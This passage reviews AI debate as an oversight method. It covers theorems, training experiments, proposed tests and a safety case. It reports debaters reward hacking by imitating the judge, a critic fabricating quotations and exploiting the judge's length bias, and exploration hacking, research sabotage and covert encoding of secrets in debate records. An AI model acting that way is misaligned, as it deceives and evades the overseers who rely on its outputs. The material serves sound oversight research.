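Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for trouble by swapping the speaking order and seeing how much the payoffs change. If the judge would end at 30% with one order and 70% with the other, every answer in between is optimal, and at least one of these answers is 20 points or more from the truth. The MNIST results fit this pattern. When the liar didn't have to name its digit, the order changed the honest side's win rate by 14 to 17 points, compared with about three when it did. But the test misses unfair questions such as the example with ten facts, where the order makes no difference.

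### Learning from verdicts

Even when optimal play is truthful, training may not find it. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should settle at optimal play. They feared that training would cycle between honesty and lying. Training against a pool of earlier versions is a partial remedy. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions did well without one.

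A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single strategy against the same opponents. If both players in a zero-sum game have low average regret, the mixture of all the strategies they have used is close to an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players might cycle through the moves forever, while each plays every move a third of the time overall. The guarantee applies only to the mixture, so a developer who deploys just the latest version of a model doesn't get it.

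*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier papers that apply this theory to debate. One is by a different group of Chen and colleagues, and Li and colleagues date it to 2023. A debate has far too many possible strategies to list, so the algorithms use a subroutine to find the best one, and they are efficient only if the work done by that subroutine isn't counted. The best reply to an obfuscated argument would be to point to its hidden flaw, so the subroutine would have to find that flaw, which real debaters can't do.

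Lechner and colleagues object more broadly that the theory of debate shows how debaters can certify an answer, such as a good seating plan, but not how they learn to find one. They also doubt that AI systems will surpass people mainly through raw computation. No physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, so a system that seems to do so has probably learned something about the cases that come up in practice.

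Their model treats debate as a series of lessons:

1. A question arrives, and one debater, the Proposer, gives a yes-or-no answer.
2. The Proposer and its opponent, the Responder, exchange a fixed number of arguments.
3. Both see the judge's verdict, but nobody tells them the right answer.
4. The next question arrives.

The debaters know a set V of rules the judge might be using, but not which one the judge is using. Under each rule, every question has one right answer, which is the one the Proposer could defend against any reply. The debaters' score is the number of wrong answers the Proposer gives over T questions.

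The first result concerns what each debater should aim for. Suppose the same question comes up every day, and the Proposer has two arguments, one decisive and one empty. The judge gives the right answer whatever the Responder says if the Proposer uses the decisive argument, but repeats the Responder's answer if it uses the empty one. Nobody knows which argument is which, so the Proposer picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until it loses.

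With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the empty argument. If the Responder always agrees, the judge repeats that wrong answer and the Proposer wins with it every day, so the expected number of wrong answers over 1,000 days is at least 250. If the Responder always objects, the Proposer drops each losing combination after one day and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

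By the usual standard, though, the agreeable Responder is playing optimally. That standard looks at a debater's worst case, and in the worst case the Proposer has the right answer and the decisive argument, so every Responder loses every time. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose to judge the Responder by its regret, which leaves out the rounds it could not have won. They prove that

number of mistakes ≤ Proposer's regret + Responder's regret.

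The proof has two cases. If the Responder could not have won a round, the Proposer is not wrong in that round. In every other round, one of the two debaters loses when it could have avoided losing. In practice, a critic rewarded for each win would probably learn to object anyway, because in this game objecting never does worse than agreeing and sometimes does better. The result is a warning about how theorists state the goal, and it doesn't show that trained critics will be lazy.

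In another of their examples, opponents who both minimise their worst-case regret can still give wrong answers to half of the questions, while two debaters who *cooperate* make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues define a number for each set V, its debate learning dimension, that measures how hard the set is for cooperating debaters. They draw a tree of everything that could happen, in which each branch is an answer and a debate that the learners might choose, and each node is a verdict and the next question. Then

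dimension = max over trees, min over paths, max over consistent rules, of the number of mistakes.

A rule is consistent if it would have produced every verdict on the path. (For infinite sets, the first "max" is a least upper bound.) The main theorem is that the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters makes exactly this many mistakes in the worst case. The count must include past mistakes because the learners never find out which of their earlier answers were wrong.

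They conclude that training with cooperating agents deserves more attention. But a developer would have trouble rewarding this kind of cooperation, because the debaters' goal is to minimise mistakes, and in this model neither they nor the judge can see when they make one. The argument for having an opponent also starts from the worry that a system may not share this goal.

The results on faulty verdicts matter more for human judges. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels and a few of them are wrong, the learner's error rate eventually approaches that of the labels. In debate, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, where d is the dimension. A randomised strategy makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

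A judge's wrong verdicts can keep debaters from learning the right answer, even in a simple case. Suppose every question has the same answer, but the debaters don't know whether it is yes or no. For each question there are four possible exchanges of arguments, and one of them misleads the judge. A random exchange gives the right verdict three times in four, so the debaters soon work out the answer, and they can keep their expected mistakes below nine however many questions follow. Now suppose that on a random third of the questions the judge gives the wrong verdict whatever the debaters say. A random exchange then gives the right verdict with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the verdicts no longer help the debaters work out the answer. Over 300 such questions, about 100 faulty rounds lead to 150 mistakes on average. This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that human error has this structure,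 but it gives a reason to doubt that debaters will average out a judge's occasional mistakes.

### A critic trained to win

The most informative experiment with trained debaters comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. Reward hacking is learning to get high rewards without doing the task well.

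In this experiment, Alice writes a solution and Bob writes a short critique of it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both parts and learns from both. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays the same throughout and solves about 67% of the problems on its own. The researchers use the right answers only to measure the results.

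Without Bob, Alice's accuracy soon fell while her rewards kept rising. She learned to write comments in her solutions that imitated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time, and by 60%, almost always. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the right answers for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without Bob and 77.3% for training on the right answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the small gain in peak accuracy. A developer who can't check answers doesn't know when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at that point.

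They also looked for the cycles that worried Irving and colleagues in 2018 by matching versions of Alice from different stages of training against earlier and later versions of Bob. Bob seemed to improve for about the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40%. After that, the results were fairly stable, with no clear sign of cycling. This is evidence that self-play can stabilize, at least in a debate with two moves.

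But the resulting play was not what the theorems describe. Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. He often conceded early in training, but rarely did later. He learned to point out steps that Alice had really skipped, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about the wording of problems, which seldom won him a majority of the votes. He ended up behaving the same way whether his instructions asked for honesty or for the strongest case against Alice.

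Bob also had to keep his critiques short. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Debate with such a judge is sound but not complete, since Bob defeats correct claims as well as false ones. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, but they also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will by default teach the players to exploit the judge's flaws unless the rules restrict them.

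A weaker judge made the debaters' behaviour worse. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to 50 words, Bob began to make up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claim that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply to Bob improved her accuracy and the judge's verdicts, but she relied on capital letters and accusations. With the stronger judge, her reply made no difference.

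A further test bears directly on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The researchers kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the right answers to train Bob in two ways. Bob learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but he improved only slowly when trained to convince the judge of the truth. So he could learn to recognise a wrong answer without learning how to show the judge that it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or too inconsistent, for Bob to learn from it.

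The rules may have made this harder. In the formal protocols, finding one bad step settles the debate. Here the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still reach a right answer, so the judge might have had to solve the whole problem even after finding a bad step.

The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and once she wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. Training overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy was about the same as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during training might be harder to correct than one merely following an instruction.

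Other trained debaters have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. The solver could already do most of these problems, and the researchers had handicapped it by cutting its reasoning short, so the experiment is a weaker test of whether debate helps a model learn.

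Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters in 2024 on questions about stories and assigned each debater the wrong answer half the time. They report that self-play training improved the judge's accuracy. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, Alice was not assigned a side, and the aim was to make her own answers more accurate.

Some related games have only one prover. Li and colleagues mention Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), who use interactive proofs to check a model's output, and Kirchner and colleagues (2024), who use them to make a model's reasoning easier to follow. Li and colleagues also mention Shao and colleagues (2025), who trained a system for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. The second critic serves the same purpose as a debater's reply and could discourage the kind of bluff that Bob learned. None of these systems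 follows a protocol from the debate theorems, so none tests the theorems' guarantees.

### Training on a formal protocol

Guan and Hou tried to follow the prover-estimator debate protocol. They describe their experiment as the first to train language models on it from start to finish. The questions were about long passages, and each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. At the end, a stronger language model stood in for the human judge.

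The prover and estimator both started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a very small model. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, in line with the theorists' advice to update the estimator more often. They rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

Neither model clearly learned anything. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage.

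Guan and Hou write that this does not refute the protocol, but they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their results don't support that diagnosis. They measured how much training had changed the prover, and it had changed very little. A prover that hasn't changed can't have learned to exploit the estimator, and its behaviour is weak evidence of where successful training would lead. The debates were also short, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment couldn't test the protocol's main purpose.

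Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the stronger model's verdicts on the sub-claims, whereas in the protocol it learns only from the game's payoffs. Even with this much more direct help, the estimator didn't become reliable. The most useful lesson may be that small models can't yet split a claim into relevant parts or put sensible probabilities on them, and the theorem assumes both abilities.

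As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have had language models play doubly-efficient debate or FBS debate. In February, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed as an open question which of the theoretical protocols would work in practice. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) returns to the doubly-efficient protocol to illustrate a new theoretical model. FBS debate is only days old. It should be easier to try than prover-estimator debate because only Alice needs training, but she would still have to split claims into relevant parts, which the prover in Guan and Hou's experiment failed to do.

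## What an experiment can confirm or refute

Guan and Hou's estimator did not learn to give useful probabilities, but this does not refute the prover-estimator theorem. A theorem states that a conclusion follows from certain premises, and if the proof is correct, no experiment can refute it. An experiment can only show that a premise fails in a particular system. The theorem's guarantee then does not apply to that system, although debate may still work there for another reason.

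A good result doesn't confirm a theorem's explanation if another mechanism would produce the same result. In the theorems, the honest side wins because it can answer whatever the liar says. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. But the study's model judge did better than it had with debate when the debaters were allowed to quote the story but not to argue. Judges could therefore have gained from the quotations even if neither debater was able to refute the other.

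### Premises and predictions

| Theorem | Premises about debaters | Premises about judge and argument | Prediction | What an experimenter can measure | Are prompted models enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPACE debate | They can find any flaw | The judge gets the final step right | The side with the right answer always wins | Judge's accuracy on final steps | No |
| Cross-examination of copies | They can find any flaw and predict the opponent's copies | The judge recognises contradictions and gets the final step right | The same, for problems in NEXP | How often copies contradict each other | No |
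| Debate query complexity | They can find any flaw | The judge can check a single gate | The judge needs to read only O(log n) bits | Bits read, accuracy | Only for small circuits |
| Doubly-efficient debate, random answers | The honest side can carry out every step | The record is complete, and small errors barely change its verdict | Honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of debates, a liar at most 2/5 | Accuracy at each step, sensitivity K | Only where they almost never make mistakes |
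| Prover-estimator debate | Alice can answer every sub-claim, and Bob replies almost as well as possible | The final human verdict is right, and honest arguments are stable | Honest Alice averages at least 1/ρ^(d+1), and some Bob holds a liar to less | ρ, Alice's accuracy, payoffs against a given Bob | Only for the honest payoff, if Alice is accurate |
| FBS debate | Bob samples correctly, and honest Alice can answer every sub-claim | The combining rule is valid, and the final human verdict is right | A liar loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and honest Alice never loses | All the premises, if the answers are known | Yes for the liar's losses, no for the honest side |

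Li and colleagues point out that in the 2018 debate protocol, Bob has to work out which of Alice's sub-claims is false. No language model can do this for the hardest problems in PSPACE. If a model playing Bob loses, the most likely explanation is that it couldn't find the false sub-claim. The theorem assumes Bob can find it, so it doesn't apply to that result. An experimenter can remove this problem by planting a flaw and telling Bob where it is. If the judge still sides with Alice, the cause must be the judge, the rules or Bob's explanation.

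Doubly-efficient debate is easier to test on a task short enough to run in full. A program can carry out the mechanical steps for both debaters, so a model only has to predict the human judgements. The experimenter can measure how accurate those predictions are by asking people to make the same judgements.

For the other two protocols, what an experiment can show depends on whether the guarantee covers every debater or only says that some suitable debater exists. In FBS debate, one way of playing Bob has a guaranteed chance of catching every lying Alice, so if even one lying Alice reliably escapes this Bob more often than the bound allows, a premise has failed. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee against lies is that for every Alice, some Bob can beat her. Finding such a Bob confirms the guarantee for that Alice, but no number of Bobs who lose to her can refute it.

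The half of the prover-estimator theorem that covers an honest Alice holds against every Bob. Suppose a main claim rests on a majority of three true sub-claims and the debate has a single split. A program that knows the answers can play the honest Alice, and she should average at least 0.44 against any Bob, whether he is prompted, trained or random. If she averages 0.3 over many debates, either the final verdicts are wrong or the experimenters set up the game incorrectly.

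Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. This works only if Bob plays well, because a lying Alice can also earn a high payoff against a weak Bob. The difference between the honest and dishonest averages may also be hard to measure. In the earlier example with ten levels, it was only about 0.0035. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting that difference with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 9,000 debates.

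### Counting the lies Bob catches

Since a short program can do Bob's sampling, FBS debate makes a numerical prediction that researchers could test before training any model.

Suppose every claim splits into seven sub-claims and is true if at least four of them are. With two levels of splitting, each main claim depends on 49 factual statements, which the experimenters have checked. They include false main claims with only three true sub-claims, and build each false sub-claim from three true statements and four false ones. Alice has to defend the main claim.

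Her best lie is to misreport a single sub-claim, so that four appear to be true. Any one of those four could overturn the verdict, which gives a fragility of exactly 4 and passes a limit of ρ = 4. Bob picks one of the four at random and has a 1/4 chance of picking the false one. Alice then has to lie again in the same way about the facts beneath it. In 500 debates, the expected number of catches is at least

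500 × (1/4)² = 31.25.

Bob catches a clumsier liar more often. If Alice says that all seven sub-claims are true, and does the same one level down, Bob can expect to catch her about 163 times. A count of 163 would therefore show that Alice lied badly, but it would be a weak test of the bound. A stronger test could use a program that knows the answers and tells the best possible lies, which would lower the expected count to about 31.

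Suppose the experimenters count only 15. If all the premises held, the chance of a count that low would be less than one in 1,000, and the chance of 22 or fewer would be less than 5%. These figures hold even if Alice learns from one debate to the next, because Bob draws new random numbers each time. At least one premise would therefore almost certainly have failed, though the theorem would still be true.

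The experimenters can find out which, because they know all the answers. If they count every debate that Alice has already lost as a catch, Bob's first pick should expose or reach a lie in at least about 125 debates, and his second pick in at least about 31. The judge should then reject every false fact that comes up.

- If the count is already too low after the first pick, Bob's program may be using the wrong probabilities, or Alice may have been able to predict his choice before she answered.
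- The combining rule may be invalid. A word can change its meaning between claims, as "between 5 and 10" did in the debate about primes, so that every sub-claim is true in some sense but the main claim is false.
- If about 31 lies reach the judge but only 15 lead to a loss, the judge is accepting half of the false facts.
- Some of the planted answers may be wrong.

A language model instructed to lie may also contradict its own verdict by reporting that most of its sub-claims are false, in which case it loses before Bob picks anything. The experimenters should count these losses separately, because enough of them could raise the total above 31 even if Bob's sampling never worked.

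The experiment should include another 500 debates in which an honest Alice defends true claims. She should win all of them, so each loss means that Alice, the judge or the experimenters made a mistake. If she loses 31, she does no better than the most careful liar.

Prompted models are enough to test Bob's sampling, since the bound applies to every Alice, trained or not. The judge needs a harder test because Alice writes her own sub-claims in the full protocol, whereas the experimenters write the facts in this design. Training would push Alice towards false claims that the judge accepts, much as Kenton and colleagues' debaters learned to exploit their judge. The judge may therefore be wrong about many of a trained model's claims even if it is right about nearly all of a prompted model's.

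Experiments can test the black-box model of human judgement behind Li and colleagues' lower bound. In that model, any human answer could change independently of the others, and with ρ = 4 and two levels, a checker needs at least 15 questions to be 95% reliable. If people reached 95% accuracy on real research questions after checking only five facts, that would be evidence against the model, though it wouldn't contradict the bound.

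### Testing for hidden flaws

The 500 debates do not test for obfuscated arguments, because Alice knows where her lie is. A test for obfuscation needs a flaw that both debaters know exists, and that the experimenters can locate and make easier or harder to find.

Products of two primes meet these conditions. The experimenters choose the primes, a quick test proves to both debaters that the product is composite, and the size of the primes determines how hard it is to factor. Suppose each debater can factor only by trial division and may do at most a million divisions. That is enough to factor any product of two 20-bit primes, but it covers less than 1% of the candidates for 30-bit primes. Alice claims that the number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten intervals, twice.

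| Protocol | Prediction for 20-bit primes | Prediction for 30-bit primes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob picks the interval to dispute | Bob wins almost every debate | Bob wins about one in 100 |
| Prover-estimator debate | A good Bob keeps Alice's average gain near zero | The same |
| FBS debate with a limit below 10 | Alice loses at once | The same |

If Alice's average gain in prover-estimator debate rises with the size of the primes, Bob is giving poor probabilities when he can't find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting these probabilities from a language model by sampling its answer repeatedly or by reading off the probability it assigns to the word that states its answer. A prompted model that gives each of the ten intervals about a 10% chance of containing the factor would pass the first part of the test without any training.

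The experimenters can also vary what the debaters know. Suppose Alice receives the factors but Bob doesn't. After one split, she can choose the interval that contains the factor and bet that Bob's 90% probability of "no factor here" is too high. She gains 0.9, whereas without the factors she would gain nothing on average. Giving Alice hints of different quality would show how quickly the protocol fails as her knowledge advantage over Bob grows.

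A long program with a planted bug would be more realistic than factoring. A failing test proves to both debaters that the bug exists, and the experimenters can limit how many times each may run the program to look for it. In half of the debates, they could tell Bob which line is wrong. If he wins only when he knows the line, he was losing because he couldn't find the bug, but if he loses either way, he can't convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues' trained critic learned to recognise wrong solutions much faster than it learned to persuade the judge, so a model can improve at one without improving as much at the other.

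The test also needs correct programs of the same length. Without them, a judge who rejects every long program would get a perfect score.

### A safety case built on debate

A developer needs more than these tests to argue that a particular AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a complete argument might look like. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for thinking that a particular use of a system is safe. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

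Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explains that this approach splits a broad safety claim into smaller problems, which researchers can work on in parallel with proofs and experiments. The 2025 sketch divides the work as follows:

| Claim | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| Good debaters exist that need only realistic computing power | Proof |
| Training has stopped improving the debaters | Observation of rewards and outputs |
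| The debaters have no much better strategy left to find | Weak theory, plus guarantees that nobody yet knows how to get |
| Their answers nearly match those from checking every branch of the debate | Proof |
| Checking every branch would give true answers | Theoretical arguments, trial debates, tests of the model that imitates human judges |
| Small errors would not change those answers | None yet |
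| The agent stays accurate while in use | Correctly configured further training |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Limits on what the agent can do |

The proofs show that honest play would win and that it is possible with a feasible amount of computing power. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such play and whether people judge well enough. No proof or workable experiment supports two of the claims, and Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

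They left the evidence box blank for one of these claims, stability. Later work makes this evidence easier to gather. In FBS debate, Bob calculates the fragility of every split, so an experimenter could record how often honest arguments pass.

The other is the claim that neither debater has a much better strategy left to find. The main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. One test Buhl and colleagues suggest is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the debaters weren't holding back. The test would also help interpret Alice's payoff in prover-estimator debate, because a large fall would show that Bob had been weak. But the same model plays both roles, and it could hold back as Bob too to keep its lies from being exposed.

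The last claim in the table determines how good the experimental results have to be. Buhl and colleagues consider an agent that works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours and sends back a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. They assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, and argue that a disaster would still require many errors together. An average error rate is therefore useful evidence here. It would be much less useful where one wrong answer could be catastrophic, because an agent that is right 99.9% of the time could choose when to be wrong.

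*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers tend to write one afterwards to justify deployment. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it starts with training design and continues into deployment. But it concentrates on one risk, sabotage by the agent, whereas a hazard analysis would also cover ordinary failures, such as a badly configured data centre.

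### Costs hidden in the notation

Many of the theorems describe how the resources a method needs grow with the length of the question, while an experiment tests models of a fixed size on questions of limited length. The function 1.001ⁿ grows exponentially, but it is smaller than n² until n reaches about 20,000. An experiment on shorter questions therefore couldn't reliably distinguish a method whose resource use grows polynomially from one whose use grows exponentially by comparing which uses fewer resources.

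Buhl and colleagues face this problem when they ask whether training can find the equilibrium. Their evidence is that a computer can find a Stackelberg equilibrium in polynomial time when it can list the whole game in a table, but debate is far too large to list. They also warn that the constants or exponents may be too large, for example because a model would need a huge tree of arguments to justify something it learned as a rule of thumb.

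Bounds without hidden constants are much easier to test. The 1/ρ^d figure in FBS debate applies whether there are seven sub-claims or seven million. For prover-estimator debate, where the bound on Bob's circuit does hide a constant, researchers could measure how much more computing power Bob needs than Alice before lying stops benefiting her. If they repeated this with models of several sizes, they could see whether the ratio stays steady or rises. A steady ratio would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the trend continues with larger models.

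### Errors that people share

The theorems treat human judgement as correct, so experimenters have to decide whether to grade a debate against human judgement or against the truth. In the test with 49 facts per question, they can do both. They can ask people to judge all 49 facts, compare the debate's verdict with the one that follows from those answers, and then compare both verdicts with the planted truth.

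Suppose that for 100 of the 500 false claims, people make enough mistakes about the facts to accept the main claim even after checking everything. The theorem then guarantees nothing against Alice on those 100, because her claims count as correct by its standard. The guarantee covers only the other 400, so the minimum expected number of catches falls from 31 to 25. An experimenter who compared the results only with the truth might attribute the six fewer catches to a fault in the protocol.

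In their 2025 sketch, Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. That expectation may be too optimistic, since Lechner and colleagues gave an example in which wrong verdicts on a random third of questions stop debaters from learning the right answer. To test for systematic errors, Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where experimenters know the answers. However, judges who do well there may still do badly on questions without known answers, and on those questions researchers can only look for biases they already know about. Nobody has worked out how low the error rate must be.

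In their 2025 sketch, Buhl and colleagues hope that AI research involves less moral and emotional bias than other subjects. Irving, a co-author, gave a reason for doubt in his comments on his post with Brown-Cohen. Many organisations plan to use methods like debate to oversee automated safety research, and people like to believe that new safety schemes will work. A judge with that bias might approve a flawed scheme even after an honest debate. Irving thinks some protocols could be robust to certain kinds of shared error, and the sketch suggests letting debaters block claims of a type that people often misjudge.

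Short final claims do not guarantee good verdicts either. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Trials with a language model as judge can't measure this kind of error, and Zhang and colleagues say that their simulations do not estimate how reliable people are.

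### Correct verdicts that disclose too much

These tests all measure whether the verdict is right. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (CSIRO, September 2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue argue that a debater can win with a correct answer and still use the debate for another purpose. Suppose Alice is arguing, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. She can prove this in many ways, and she might choose evidence that also suggests someone neglected the maintenance, although nobody asked about that.

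They analyse doubly-efficient debate with random answers, where Alice states a probability at each step. To reveal a secret yes or no, she could add a small amount Δ to every probability she states if the answer is yes, and subtract Δ if it is no. With K = 1 and the protocol's original constants, she can shift each probability by just under 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. An honest Bob will almost never have grounds for a challenge, and her chance of winning changes by less than 1.5 percentage points.

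But the shifts add up over many steps. If the probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1 and the secret is hard to guess beforehand, the share of the secret that a record of T steps reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it reaches a fixed level. The square appears for the same reason that it takes about 1/Δ² tosses to detect a coin's bias of Δ. With Δ = 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. With these constants, a record long enough for the protocol to save human effort (about 20 million judgements) would also reveal much of the secret.

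The analysis assumes that the verifier sees the whole record. In the original protocol, the judge reads only a few entries, which would reveal very little. The danger is greater if a company keeps complete records for audits or reuses them elsewhere.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* partly addresses this problem by letting Bob also challenge the average error over the last W steps. With W = 10,000, he can expose a constant shift of 1/15,000, less than a sixth of the shift Alice could use before. But the judge then has to check 10,000 entries instead of one. Alice could also evade this check by adding Δ at some steps and subtracting it at others, in a pattern that the intended reader knows. The average error would stay close to zero, and the record would carry just as much information.

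Researchers could look for this kind of leak in debates between language models by giving Alice a secret bit, rewarding her for hinting at it without losing, and training a classifier to guess the bit from the transcripts. If the classifier beats chance while Alice's win rate and the judge's accuracy stay the same, the debates are leaking information that the usual measures don't detect.
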